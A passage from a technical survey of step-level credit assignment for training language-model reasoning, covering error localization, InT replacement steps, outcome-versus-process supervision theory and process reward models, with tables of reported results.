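One of their examples shows how long an error can go unnoticed. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. At step 14, the model claimed that a sequence with finitely many such blocks must eventually repeat. It never questioned this claim, and at step 145 it answered that the number of blocks must be infinite, when the correct answer is 2,026.

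*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that errors often emerge early and then spread through steps that look sound. It studied a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, on competition problems, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and people checking its labels. The two findings are compatible if a chain has several hundred steps, because step 50 is still near the beginning. Yang and colleagues also told their judges to ignore any error the model later corrected, which moves the "first" error later in some chains.

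In either case, the error's position varies too much for a fixed rule to target it. A hint at the start of a problem does little to prevent a mistake at step 100, and a reset to a random step will rarely land near that mistake.

### InT: replacing the faulty step

Yang and colleagues' *intervention training* (InT) goes beyond a reset by supplying a better step. The model receives the problem, a reference solution and its own failed chain. It checks each step against the solution, identifies the first serious error, and writes a single replacement step, usually under 200 tokens long. The same model can do all of this because comparing a chain with a known solution is easier than solving the problem.

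For the sequence problem, the replacement step was a hint to use a sequence of only 0s and 1s, such as the "Fibonacci word", which never settles into a repeating pattern. The step included the fact that this sequence has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k, which gives the answer, 2,026, when k = 2,025. InT discards replacement steps that state the final answer, but this one passed the model's own check because it doesn't contain the number 2,026. Some of InT's benefit may therefore come from hints that give away most of the solution.

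To test whether the replacement step is necessary, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts and sampled new answers from different starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Prefix before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Prefix including the error | 29 | 0.07% |
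| Prefix before the error, plus a replacement step written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Prefix before the error, plus a replacement step written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the step | 101 | 2.87% |

Restarting before the error was no better than starting afresh, and hardly better than keeping the error. The paper reports sampling 32 answers per problem, but 0.10% of 334 × 32 answers is only about 11 correct answers, and solving 40 problems takes at least 40. The figures would be consistent with about 128 answers per problem. The first three rows would then represent about 42, 31 and 30 correct answers, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

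The replacement step made a much larger difference, but mainly when the model could consult the reference solution. Without the reference solution, the model solved only seven more problems than it did by starting over.

### Training on the replacement steps

InT next fine-tunes the model to write the replacement steps itself. Yang and colleagues compared several choices of training text on 235 problems:

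| Training text | Problems solved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement step, keeping only steps that led to at least one correct answer | 202 |
| The same, without that filter | 196 |
| Replacement step without the prefix | 162 |
| Prefix, replacement step and the rest of a correct answer | 111 |

Training on the prefix helps because a replacement step is useful only in its context. If the model stopped writing similar prefixes, it would make different mistakes, and the replacement would no longer apply. SRPO, by contrast, masks the prefix. It can do so because it draws new chains from the current model throughout training, whereas InT collects its corrections once, in advance. Yang and colleagues think that training on the rest of the answer does harm because it narrows the range of solutions the model will later explore.

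Fine-tuning raises the probability of the replacement step at the branch point, which leaves less probability for the false one. InT can therefore assign blame to the false step without estimating any values. It also prepares the model for problems that would otherwise give GRPO no training signal because every answer fails. About 4,000 hard problems yielded 1,076 usable replacement steps. After fine-tuning on these and then 400 training steps of ordinary GRPO, the model answered the training problems correctly 28.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% after GRPO alone.

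The gains on new problems were smaller. The table shows accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, and average accuracy across that benchmark and three other competition sets.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| GRPO alone | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on whole reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 34.9% |

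On IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy more than doubled from 11.68% to 25.62%, but GRPO alone reached 23.46%. InT's own contribution was about two points, the equivalent of roughly one problem in a test set of 40. Its average advantage over GRPO on the four test sets was three points. (The paper reports a larger advantage, 33.7 to 28.3, because its average includes the training problems.)

Training on whole reference solutions worked poorly, so access to correct solutions was not enough. The model being trained often assigns low probability to text written by people or by another model, and learning to imitate that text can disrupt reasoning that already works. An InT example is mostly the model's own words, with one short correction.

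*MInTRL* (2026) applies such corrections during reinforcement learning itself. A judge finds where a chain went wrong, keeps the steps before that point and adds a short correction. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, so the method uses it only early in training, when the model most needs help to reach any correct answers, and then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When is it enough to find the branch point?

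A reset doesn't change what the model tends to write next. It only lets the model choose again. The value of a prefix s is

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) V(s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a next, and V(s, a) is the value after that step. At the branch point of the coat problem, the weaker model often enough writes 0.88P, so V(s) is 0.375 and four continuations will contain at least one success 85% of the time. Finding the branch point is enough in that case.

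Now suppose that the only good next step leads to success 90% of the time, but the model writes it once in a thousand attempts. The value of the prefix is then 0.0009, and 32 continuations have less than a 3% chance of including a success. Adding the step by hand raises the success rate to 90%. Both branch points have a better continuation, but at the second the model will almost never generate it without help.

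A reset also has to work better than a fresh attempt, which doesn't require finding the error. It does so only if the correct steps before the error brought the model closer to a solution. In the coat problem they did not, because step 1 only gives the price. On harder problems, the early steps may be correct but follow an unhelpful approach, and continuing from them can then work less well than starting over. This could be one reason restarting before the error helped so little on Yang and colleagues' 334 problems. Another is that a 4-billion-parameter model may often have identified the wrong step.

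A second experiment in their appendix had a different result. It used 235 problems that a smaller model, e3-1.7B, had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors. Fresh attempts solved 98 of the problems, restarting before the error solved 120, and adding Gemini's replacement step solved 145. Restarting before the error alone provided nearly half of the total gain over fresh attempts. The fresh attempts succeeded about ten times as often as in the first experiment, so the model was probably closer to being able to solve these problems. The stronger judge may also have chosen better restart points.

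Sometimes a model needs a prompt to change course but doesn't need to be given a better step. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed reasoning chains from Qwen3-4B and continued each one 16 times from each of ten points. In their examples, the success rate was high for continuations from early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low for later ones. They trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed chain, with the success of the continuations as its only reward. At the cut, they added the instruction "Resolve this concisely."

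The instruction worked only when it appeared as a new message from the user. Inserting text into the model's own reasoning, whether a similar instruction, "Wait" or "turtle", left the success rate close to that of a plain reset. The model seems to have treated the inserted words as part of its existing line of thought. With the new message, cutting the reasoning at the learned point worked better than cutting it at a random point, cutting it at the start or making a fresh attempt.

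Across four models and six math benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy from 37.1%, for 32 ordinary answers, to 55.3%. Part of that gain comes from finishing within the token limit, since many of the original chains ran out of tokens and the instruction asks for brevity. When Jeon and colleagues doubled the limit, the method's lead over the best competing correction method fell from 16.2 points to 4.9. The learned cut may therefore often mark where a chain began to repeat itself, which is not necessarily where a false premise first appeared.

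*From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) studied what happens when a stronger teacher model writes part of a student model's reasoning. On harder problems, the teacher had to write more text to achieve a similar share of the possible improvement. The best place for that text also differed between datasets.

The student must also be able to build on what the teacher supplies. *PIVOT* (2026) describes a number puzzle for which a teacher wrote the first 4,096 tokens of the solution. Continuing from there, the teacher solved the puzzle in all four attempts, while the student failed all four. This is only one puzzle, but it illustrates how much a prefix's value depends on the model that continues from it. A replacement step therefore has to be judged by whether that model succeeds. InT does this by keeping only the steps that led its own model to a correct answer.

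## Can credit for steps be recovered from final outcomes alone?

Resets, judges and replacement steps all add information to the original answers and their grades. They would be unnecessary if a large collection of graded answers were enough to assign credit to steps. A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to support this possibility. The paper compares outcome supervision, which uses only the total reward of each chain, with process supervision, which uses a reward for every step, on a fixed dataset. If the data are varied enough, outcome supervision needs more chains than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor, meaning a fixed power of the chain's length.

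### Fitting step rewards to totals

The proof relies on a simple procedure that converts totals into step rewards:

1. Split the chains into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, by minimizing the squared difference.
3. Use the fitted function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

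Suppose a teacher marks answers to the coat problem out of ten, with six marks for the premise and four for the arithmetic, but records only the total. Answers with both parts right get 10, those with only the premise right get 6, and those with only the arithmetic right get 4. Comparing these totals shows that a correct premise adds six marks and correct arithmetic adds four. The exact mark given to each part remains ambiguous, because adding one mark to every premise, right or wrong, and taking one from all arithmetic would leave the totals unchanged. This doesn't matter for learning, since the same answers still score best.

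The theorem therefore limits the error in a policy's predicted average reward, not the error in the individual step rewards. Let J(π) be the true average total for policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of chains, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data cover the policy. The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor. To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to H³C. For 50 steps, H³ is 125,000, so a polynomial factor can still be large. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a smaller power of H would be enough.

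### What counts as good coverage?

For each state and each step available there, the coverage ratio is the probability that π reaches that state and takes that step, divided by the probability that the policy that generated the data does so. C is the largest of these ratios. *Whole-chain coverage* is the largest such ratio for complete chains.

Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, A and B, and the state records only how many steps have passed. The data policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and π always chooses A. At every step, π is twice as likely as the data policy to choose A, so C is 2. The data policy chooses A ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so whole-chain coverage is 1,024. With 50 steps, C is still 2, but whole-chain coverage is about 10¹⁵.

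The proof rules out a problem that had led researchers to expect outcome supervision to depend on whole-chain coverage. Because the learner sees only totals, the fitted rewards might be too high early in a chain and too low later, so that the errors cancel in the data but not under a new policy. The proof uses states that many chains share. If many beginnings lead to the same state, each can combine with many endings. Errors that varied between the beginnings could not cancel against all those endings, so the fitted totals would visibly differ from the observed ones.

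### How far does the theorem reach language models?

In written reasoning, the state is the whole text so far. If the ten-step task worked this way, the state before the last choice would record the nine earlier ones. The data policy would reach that state and choose A only once in 1,024 attempts, so C would also be 1,024. Step-level coverage would then be no easier to achieve than whole-chain coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of direct preference optimization, which trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The argument about shared states also no longer applies, because each prefix can be reached in only one way.

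The theorem also does not identify which step is wrong. When only the final answer earns a reward, the true reward for every earlier step is 0. A fitted function could give 0 to steps 1 to 5 of the coat problem and assign the reward for the entire answer to step 6. It would match every total and satisfy the theorem without showing that step 2 was false.

Outcome supervision is still worse than step-level supervision by at most a polynomial factor. Poor coverage harms both, since in the worst case any algorithm needs at least about C/ε² chains to get within ε of the best policy, even if it sees the step rewards. But C can now grow exponentially with chain length, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either kind of supervision will work with few samples.

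Coverage is less of a problem when training changes the model only slightly. If a model already takes each of 50 correct steps with probability 0.99, and training raises that to 1, whole-chain coverage is 1.65. If it starts at 0.9, coverage is 194. Reinforcement learning for language models usually makes small updates and then collects new answers, which should keep coverage low. However, the theorem applies only to fixed datasets.

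*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for learners that collect their own data. The guarantee depends on H³ and on *coverability*, the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. The paper also constructs a two-step problem with a reward function of d parameters, where learning from step rewards requires about d² samples and learning from outcome rewards requires a number exponential in d. Fitting the rewards first and then learning from them can also fail when the learner collects its own data, because a bad fit may steer the learner away from the chains that would correct it.

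Even a polynomial gap can matter in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies how many labeled examples it takes to train a verifier of reasoning chains. If the steps are not redundant, process supervision reduces this number by a factor of roughly n/ln n for chains of n steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows for a gap of this size.

### Advantages as step rewards

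Jia and colleagues also ask which step rewards to use when continuations are available. The *Q-function* gives the expected reward after taking a particular step from a particular state. In written reasoning, this is the value of the prefix that includes the new step. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate this value. The *advantage* is this value minus the value of the prefix before the step.

If training uses the advantages of some policy μ as step rewards, the average total step reward for policy π is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) is the same for every π, the best policy doesn't change. This holds for any μ, including a weak model, but a counterexample shows that it doesn't hold when Q-functions are used as step rewards instead.

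In that example, a learner first picks an elegant or a clumsy method and then carries it out well or badly. The elegant method earns 1 if done well and 0 if done badly, and the clumsy one earns 2/3 if done well and 1/2 if done badly. The policy μ picks the elegant method and would carry out either method badly. The table shows the totals for doing each method well.

| Step rewards | Elegant method | Clumsy method |
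|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| Q-function of μ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Advantages of μ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-function favors the clumsy method because it counts some of the reward twice. It gives 1/2 for choosing the method, which is the average reward μ would earn later, and then gives the full 2/3 when the reward arrives.

Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, explains why subtraction fixes this. It adds the change in a *potential* Φ to each reward:

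r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) restates the guarantee that any policy that is optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the original ones. With γ = 1, the changes to the rewards telescope, as TD errors do. In written reasoning, if Φ is the value of a prefix and is 0 once the answer is complete, the shaped reward equals the advantage.

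The difference also matters in the coat problem. The stronger model's value is 0.6 at the start and 0.1 after the false premise, and we suppose it is 0.9 after the model writes 0.88P. One chain solves the problem in three steps. Another names the price P, restates the problem four times, writes 0.9P and gives a wrong answer.

| Chain | Q-function at each step | Total of Q-function | Total of advantages |
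|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Wrong, seven steps | 0.6 five times, 0.1, 0 | 3.1 | −0.6 |

With the Q-function as the reward, the wrong chain gets the higher total because each restatement adds another 0.6. If advantages are used instead, the restatements add nothing and the false premise subtracts 0.5. The Q-function is still suitable for comparing alternative next steps from the same prefix, but it causes this problem when training adds up its values along a chain.

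The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. It therefore doesn't help with problems that μ never solves, where every step of a failed chain has an advantage of 0.

### Implicit process rewards

Estimating advantages usually requires continuations or a critic. Some methods instead train a PRM on graded answers so that its step scores, when combined, predict the outcome. These methods differ mainly in how they combine the scores.

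*Implicit process rewards*, which Lifan Yuan and others proposed in 2024, use addition. The method trains a language model on answers labeled right or wrong and compares it with a fixed reference copy. A step's score is

β × ln [P(step | prefix) / P_ref(step | prefix)]

where β is a scaling constant. The sum over all steps is the score for the whole answer, and training raises it for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. If training halves the probability of "the bill is 0.9P", for example, that step scores −0.69β.

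*The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that addition gives every step equal credit for the outcome, whichever step was responsible. GRPO has the same weakness.

### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang and colleagues combine step scores by multiplication. Their model predicts hₜ, the probability that step t is the first to make the chain wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the chain is still sound after step t is

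Sₜ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

and the reward for step t is ln(1 − hₜ). If h is 0.02 for step 1 of the coat problem and 0.80 for step 2, the rewards are −0.02 and −1.61, and the chain has about a 20% chance of being sound after step 2.

This reward comes from potential-based shaping, with ln Sₜ as the potential. The original guarantee doesn't fully carry over, because this potential isn't 0 at the end of the chain. The rewards add up to the log of the predicted probability of success, so training on them is only as reliable as that prediction. Unlike value, Sₜ starts at 1 however hard the problem is and can never rise, so the method can't reward step 6 of the coat problem for identifying the mismatch.

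This model can't locate the error from outcomes alone. An h of 0.95 at step 2 and an h of 0.95 at step 6 predict failure equally well if the other values are 0, so training also uses labels for the first error, derived from Math-Shepherd's continuations. An experiment tested how many of these labels the method needs by using it to choose among sampled answers to MATH500 problems.

| Share of first-error labels used | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
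|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| All | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Without first-error labels, the method did worse in both tests than an ordinary outcome reward model, which scored 51.6% and 49.2%. These tests measure answer selection, not error localization, but the results suggest that linking steps to outcomes by a formula isn't enough to recover useful step scores.

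### The weakest link

*Learnable credit assignment*, the method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, treats a chain as wrong if any of its prefixes contains an error. The process reward model (PRM) predicts an error probability pₜ for each prefix, and training combines these into one prediction for the chain. Taking the largest pₜ, the obvious way to combine them, produced a PRM that gave meaningful scores only at the last prefix, which contains the whole chain and is enough to predict the outcome.

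They replaced the maximum with a weighted average, in which prefix t has a weight proportional to e^(pₜ/α). Prefixes that look more erroneous count for more, but every prefix counts. Suppose α = 1 and a model gives the first five prefixes of the failed coat chain an error probability of 0 and the last a probability of 1. The combined prediction is only 0.35, so training penalizes it. A model that gives 0.1 to the first prefix and 0.9 to the other five predicts 0.83. The weighted average therefore encourages the model to detect an error before the end.

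It also encourages the model to mark the sound first step as an error, because that would further raise the prediction for the failed chain. Only successful chains that contain the same step push its score down. The paper proves that the correct prefix labels are the best solution for a small enough α. The proof assumes, among other things, that sound prefixes are not too much more common in failed chains than in successful ones. This assumption fails for problems the model never solves, where even a sound prefix appears only in failed chains.

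The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench for PRMs that the researchers trained on the same two base models.

| Method | Source of labels | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit process rewards | Final answers | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Learnable credit assignment | Final answers | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | Continuations | 25.3 | 30.8 |

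Learnable credit assignment did best on average, without sampling any continuations. But with the larger model, it scored 19.9 on Omni-MATH, while implicit process rewards scored 25.1. The researchers chose α using the step labels in ProcessBench's MATH subset, so the method needed a few step labels for tuning.

A separate test used the human step judgments in PRM800K to label each chain by whether it contained an error, instead of by whether its answer was right. With these labels, the method came close to a process reward model trained on step labels. This suggests that part of the difficulty in the main experiment came from answers that were right despite faulty reasoning.

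### Breaks and repairs

A chain can also recover from an error, which the weakest-link rule doesn't allow for. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* models recovery by giving each step two probabilities. The *break* probability, bₜ, is the chance that the step makes a valid chain invalid, and the *repair* probability, ρₜ, is the chance that it makes an invalid chain valid again. If gₜ is the probability that the chain is valid after step t, then

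gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)ρₜ

Suppose the chain is certainly valid after step 1 of the coat problem and the false premise has a break probability of 0.8. The probability that the chain is valid then falls to 0.2. If a later step replaces 0.9P with 0.88P and has a repair probability of 0.9, this probability rises to 0.92. If every repair probability is 0, the formula becomes the product used in conditional reward modeling.

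Training compares the last g with the outcome and passes the error back through every step. The signal that reaches step t is proportional to the product of (1 − b − ρ) over all later steps. It fades like credit under λ, but the model learns the rate. None of the signal fades if b and ρ are both 0, while 13% remains after 50 steps if both are 0.02 at every step.

The method normally trains on both human step labels and outcomes. This combination scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 for step labels alone and 56.2 for outcomes alone. Blocking the outcome error from reaching earlier steps lowered the combined score to 61.8, so outcomes did help the model judge those steps. Removing repairs lowered the combined score less, to 64.5.

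The outcome-only score is much higher than the previous methods' scores, but the base model and data also differed. In particular, the outcome labels had been filtered with the help of a language model to remove cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed.

### Learning to judge steps by judging answers

These methods all score each step directly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to reason about a solution before judging it. In this method, called TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), the model examines the solution, labels every step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the step labels, which never receive a reward of their own.

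The idea is that a judge who finds the false premise is more likely to realize that $195.56 is wrong. The table compares ProcessBench scores for several ways of using Qwen3 4B Instruct.

| Method | Labeled solutions used for training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit process rewards | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| Implicit process rewards | 197,000 | 41.5 |
| Prompting, without further training | None | 63.8 |
| TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 |

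TIPS raised the score of the Thinking version of the same model from 60.3 to 85.2. GPRM reached 75.8, and GPT-5.4 Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 79 with prompting alone. Only o1-mini scored slightly higher than TIPS, at 87.9. Training the Instruct version to solve problems instead left its score at 62.8, so the gain doesn't simply come from becoming better at mathematics.

When the model had to give its labels without writing out its reasoning first, training raised its score by only 0.7 points. Its high score before training suggests that it was already fairly good at recognizing wrong steps. Outcome rewards strengthened that ability, and the prompt included an instruction to look for the first invalid step. TIPS therefore doesn't show that outcomes alone can teach a model what an error is.

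Fan and colleagues use information theory to describe when the method should work. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the correct step labels, D the correctness of the final answer, and R the model's internal representation before it reasons. They prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning adds about which steps are correct. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and H_b(Pₑ) accounts for the judge's error rate, Pₑ. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew which steps were correct.

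Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss (one bit), and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels. If half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome remains once the labels are known, this minimum falls to 0.03 bits. The method therefore depends mainly on outcomes tracking step correctness.

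However, the bound can't guarantee that the judge locates the error. It never exceeds one bit, while identifying the first error in an eight-step solution, or finding that there is none, can take more than three bits. A judge could solve the coat problem independently, get $200, and reject the answer of $195.56 without checking any of the steps. The evidence that TIPS learns to locate errors comes from the experiments.

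Something like this shortcut appeared in one experiment. During training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both.

The condition also holds less well for agents. On AgentProcessBench, TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at locating the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it left out a necessary action or gathered too little evidence. Every recorded step can then be correct even though the task failed.

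## Does step-level credit train better models than outcome-only reward?

Locating errors accurately helps training only if the resulting step-level credit produces a better model than outcome rewards do. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by *expert iteration*, in which the model writes many solutions, a selection rule picks the best ones, and the model learns to imitate them.

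They measured final-answer error and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a trained scorer picked one.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
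| Expert iteration on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Expert iteration on final answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Expert iteration with an outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with an outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with a step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

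In the paper's best-known result, shown in the first two rows, training on final answers alone gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, but led to faulty reasoning more often. One solution with the right answer contained the line "there are 2 days in a day".

The last two rows test step rewards more directly than imitating human solutions does, and their results are nearly equal. The scorer trained only on outcomes had apparently learned to check the reasoning, since its judgments matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Using it to choose which whole solutions the model imitated cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore came from choosing better solutions to imitate, without assigning credit to individual steps.

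The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model. The 3.4% could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on how one treats disagreements between raters. Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers.

### Choosing answers is not training

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels in training scorers to pick a correct solution from many. It kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so it did not test whether step labels train that model better. A scorer trained on PRM800K's step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two trained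 scorers had different training data, but step labels also did better when smaller scorers were trained on identical solutions.

Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among finished solutions and chose not to do reinforcement learning. Choosing requires only one score per solution, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A scorer can choose solutions well without showing a model which step to change. In training, its scores must also stay accurate as the model's answers change.

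### Rewarding progress under another model

By 2024, automatically generated step scores had improved reinforcement learning by only 1% to 2% over outcome reward models, according to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that those scores measured the wrong thing. Their own method rewards a step for *progress*, the change it makes in the chance that a second model, the *prover*, will solve the problem. A network called a *process advantage verifier* (PAV) learns to predict this change. The total reward for step a after prefix s is

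Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

The first term is the chance that the model in training, π, succeeds after the step. The second is the step's advantage under the prover, μ, multiplied by a weight α.

The prover has to be a different model. If it were the same one, the second term would push training in the same direction as the first, and the expected update would be the outcome-reward update multiplied by 1 + α. (Better estimates of a model's own advantages can still reduce noise, which is how VinePPO helps.)

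The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to build a stronger prover is to give the original model K attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. A success rate of p then becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table applies this formula to the weaker model's values in the coat problem.

| Attempts, K | Value before the false premise | Value after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
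| 4 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

With four attempts, the prover makes the false premise stand out twice as clearly as the model's own value does. With 64, it nearly always recovers from the false premise, so the premise gets almost no blame. Setlur and colleagues likewise found in experiments that provers worked best with more than one attempt, but not too many. A prover can even be weaker than the model being trained, as long as it distinguishes that model's good steps from its bad ones.

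Gemma 2 models trained by reinforcement learning with PAVs were over 6% more accurate than those trained with outcome reward models, and they needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. They also solved hard problems that they had failed to solve in a very large number of attempts before this training. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, because a promising early step earns credit even if the chain later fails. But training the verifier takes extra computation, since the prover must write solutions and then continue from many of their prefixes.

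### Asking a judge about every step

The largest gains come from Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, published in December 2026. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step an agent takes, it asks whether the step made progress towards completing the task. If pₖ is the answer for step k, the advantage becomes

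Aₖ = A_GRPO + w(pₖ − mean(p)) / std(p)

where the mean and standard deviation run over all steps in eight attempts at the same task, and w is a weight.

They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They also added the same credit to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already assign credit to steps by comparing the outcomes of attempts that pass through the same state.

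| Method | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with DM-PRM | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 90.0% | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 91.3% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 94.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |

GRPO's gain on ALFWorld has a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 30 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But GiGPO gained 20 points over GRPO without a judge, so most of the benefit of step-level credit on ALFWorld was achievable from outcomes alone. GiGPO depends on attempts returning to the same states, which happens often in a household game but rarely in written reasoning.

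The judge is most useful when every attempt at a task fails, because GRPO then gets no training signal. This happened for nine of the 16 tasks in the first round of ALFWorld training and 14 of 16 on WebShop. In one group of failed attempts, the judge gave high scores for opening the fridge and taking a potato, and scores near zero for actions that had no effect.

DM-PRM doesn't pass later steps' scores back to earlier steps. If an agent picks up a mug when the task requires a cup and fails 30 steps later, the wrong pickup gets an extra penalty only if the judge gives that step a low score. The judge often scores such mistakes correctly. In a test on a mixture of expert and random play, taking an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.07 for taking any other object.

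The judge also receives the full attempt, including whether it succeeded. On ALFWorld, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in scores, while the kind of action explained 39%. On WebShop, the judge is instructed to use the outcome when deciding whether the agent opened the right product. DM-PRM therefore partly redistributes the outcome reward among the steps.

It also adds information that GRPO never receives. In the ALFWorld question, progress includes going to a place the agent has not yet searched. Agents trained with DM-PRM spent 38% of their steps going to new places, compared with 14% for GRPO. Some of the improvement probably comes from this written advice on how to search rather than from tracing failures to their causes.

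### When the wrong baseline discourages buying

The formula above compares each step with the average step. This caused a problem on WebShop, where an agent can succeed only by buying something. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases averaged 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Purchases therefore received negative credit and searches received positive credit. In a pilot run, attempts ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 in three rounds.

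Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases. The credit then favors better purchases without favoring browsing over buying, and the outcome reward determines how often the model does each. They also reduced the weight w from 1 to 0.3.

A true advantage would not need this repair, because it compares a step with the alternatives at the same prefix. Buying the wrong lamp is a bad choice on that lamp's page, but that doesn't make buying worse than searching in general. DM-PRM's credit also isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which behavior is best.

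The judge added less than 2% to training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run. The runs still finished sooner than GRPO's because the agents needed fewer steps. In the WebShop test reported in the table, most goals also appeared in training. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, based on one run of each method.

### Penalizing earlier errors more heavily

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, designed a training method specifically for early errors that spread. Their method, MRPO, trains models to answer open-ended questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini marks each sentence of the reasoning as valid or invalid, with the right answer and a reference explanation to consult. If the final answer is wrong, step k of K receives

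- −exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) × |A| if it is invalid
- +|A| if it is valid

where A is the GRPO advantage. If the answer is right, every step keeps the ordinary advantage.

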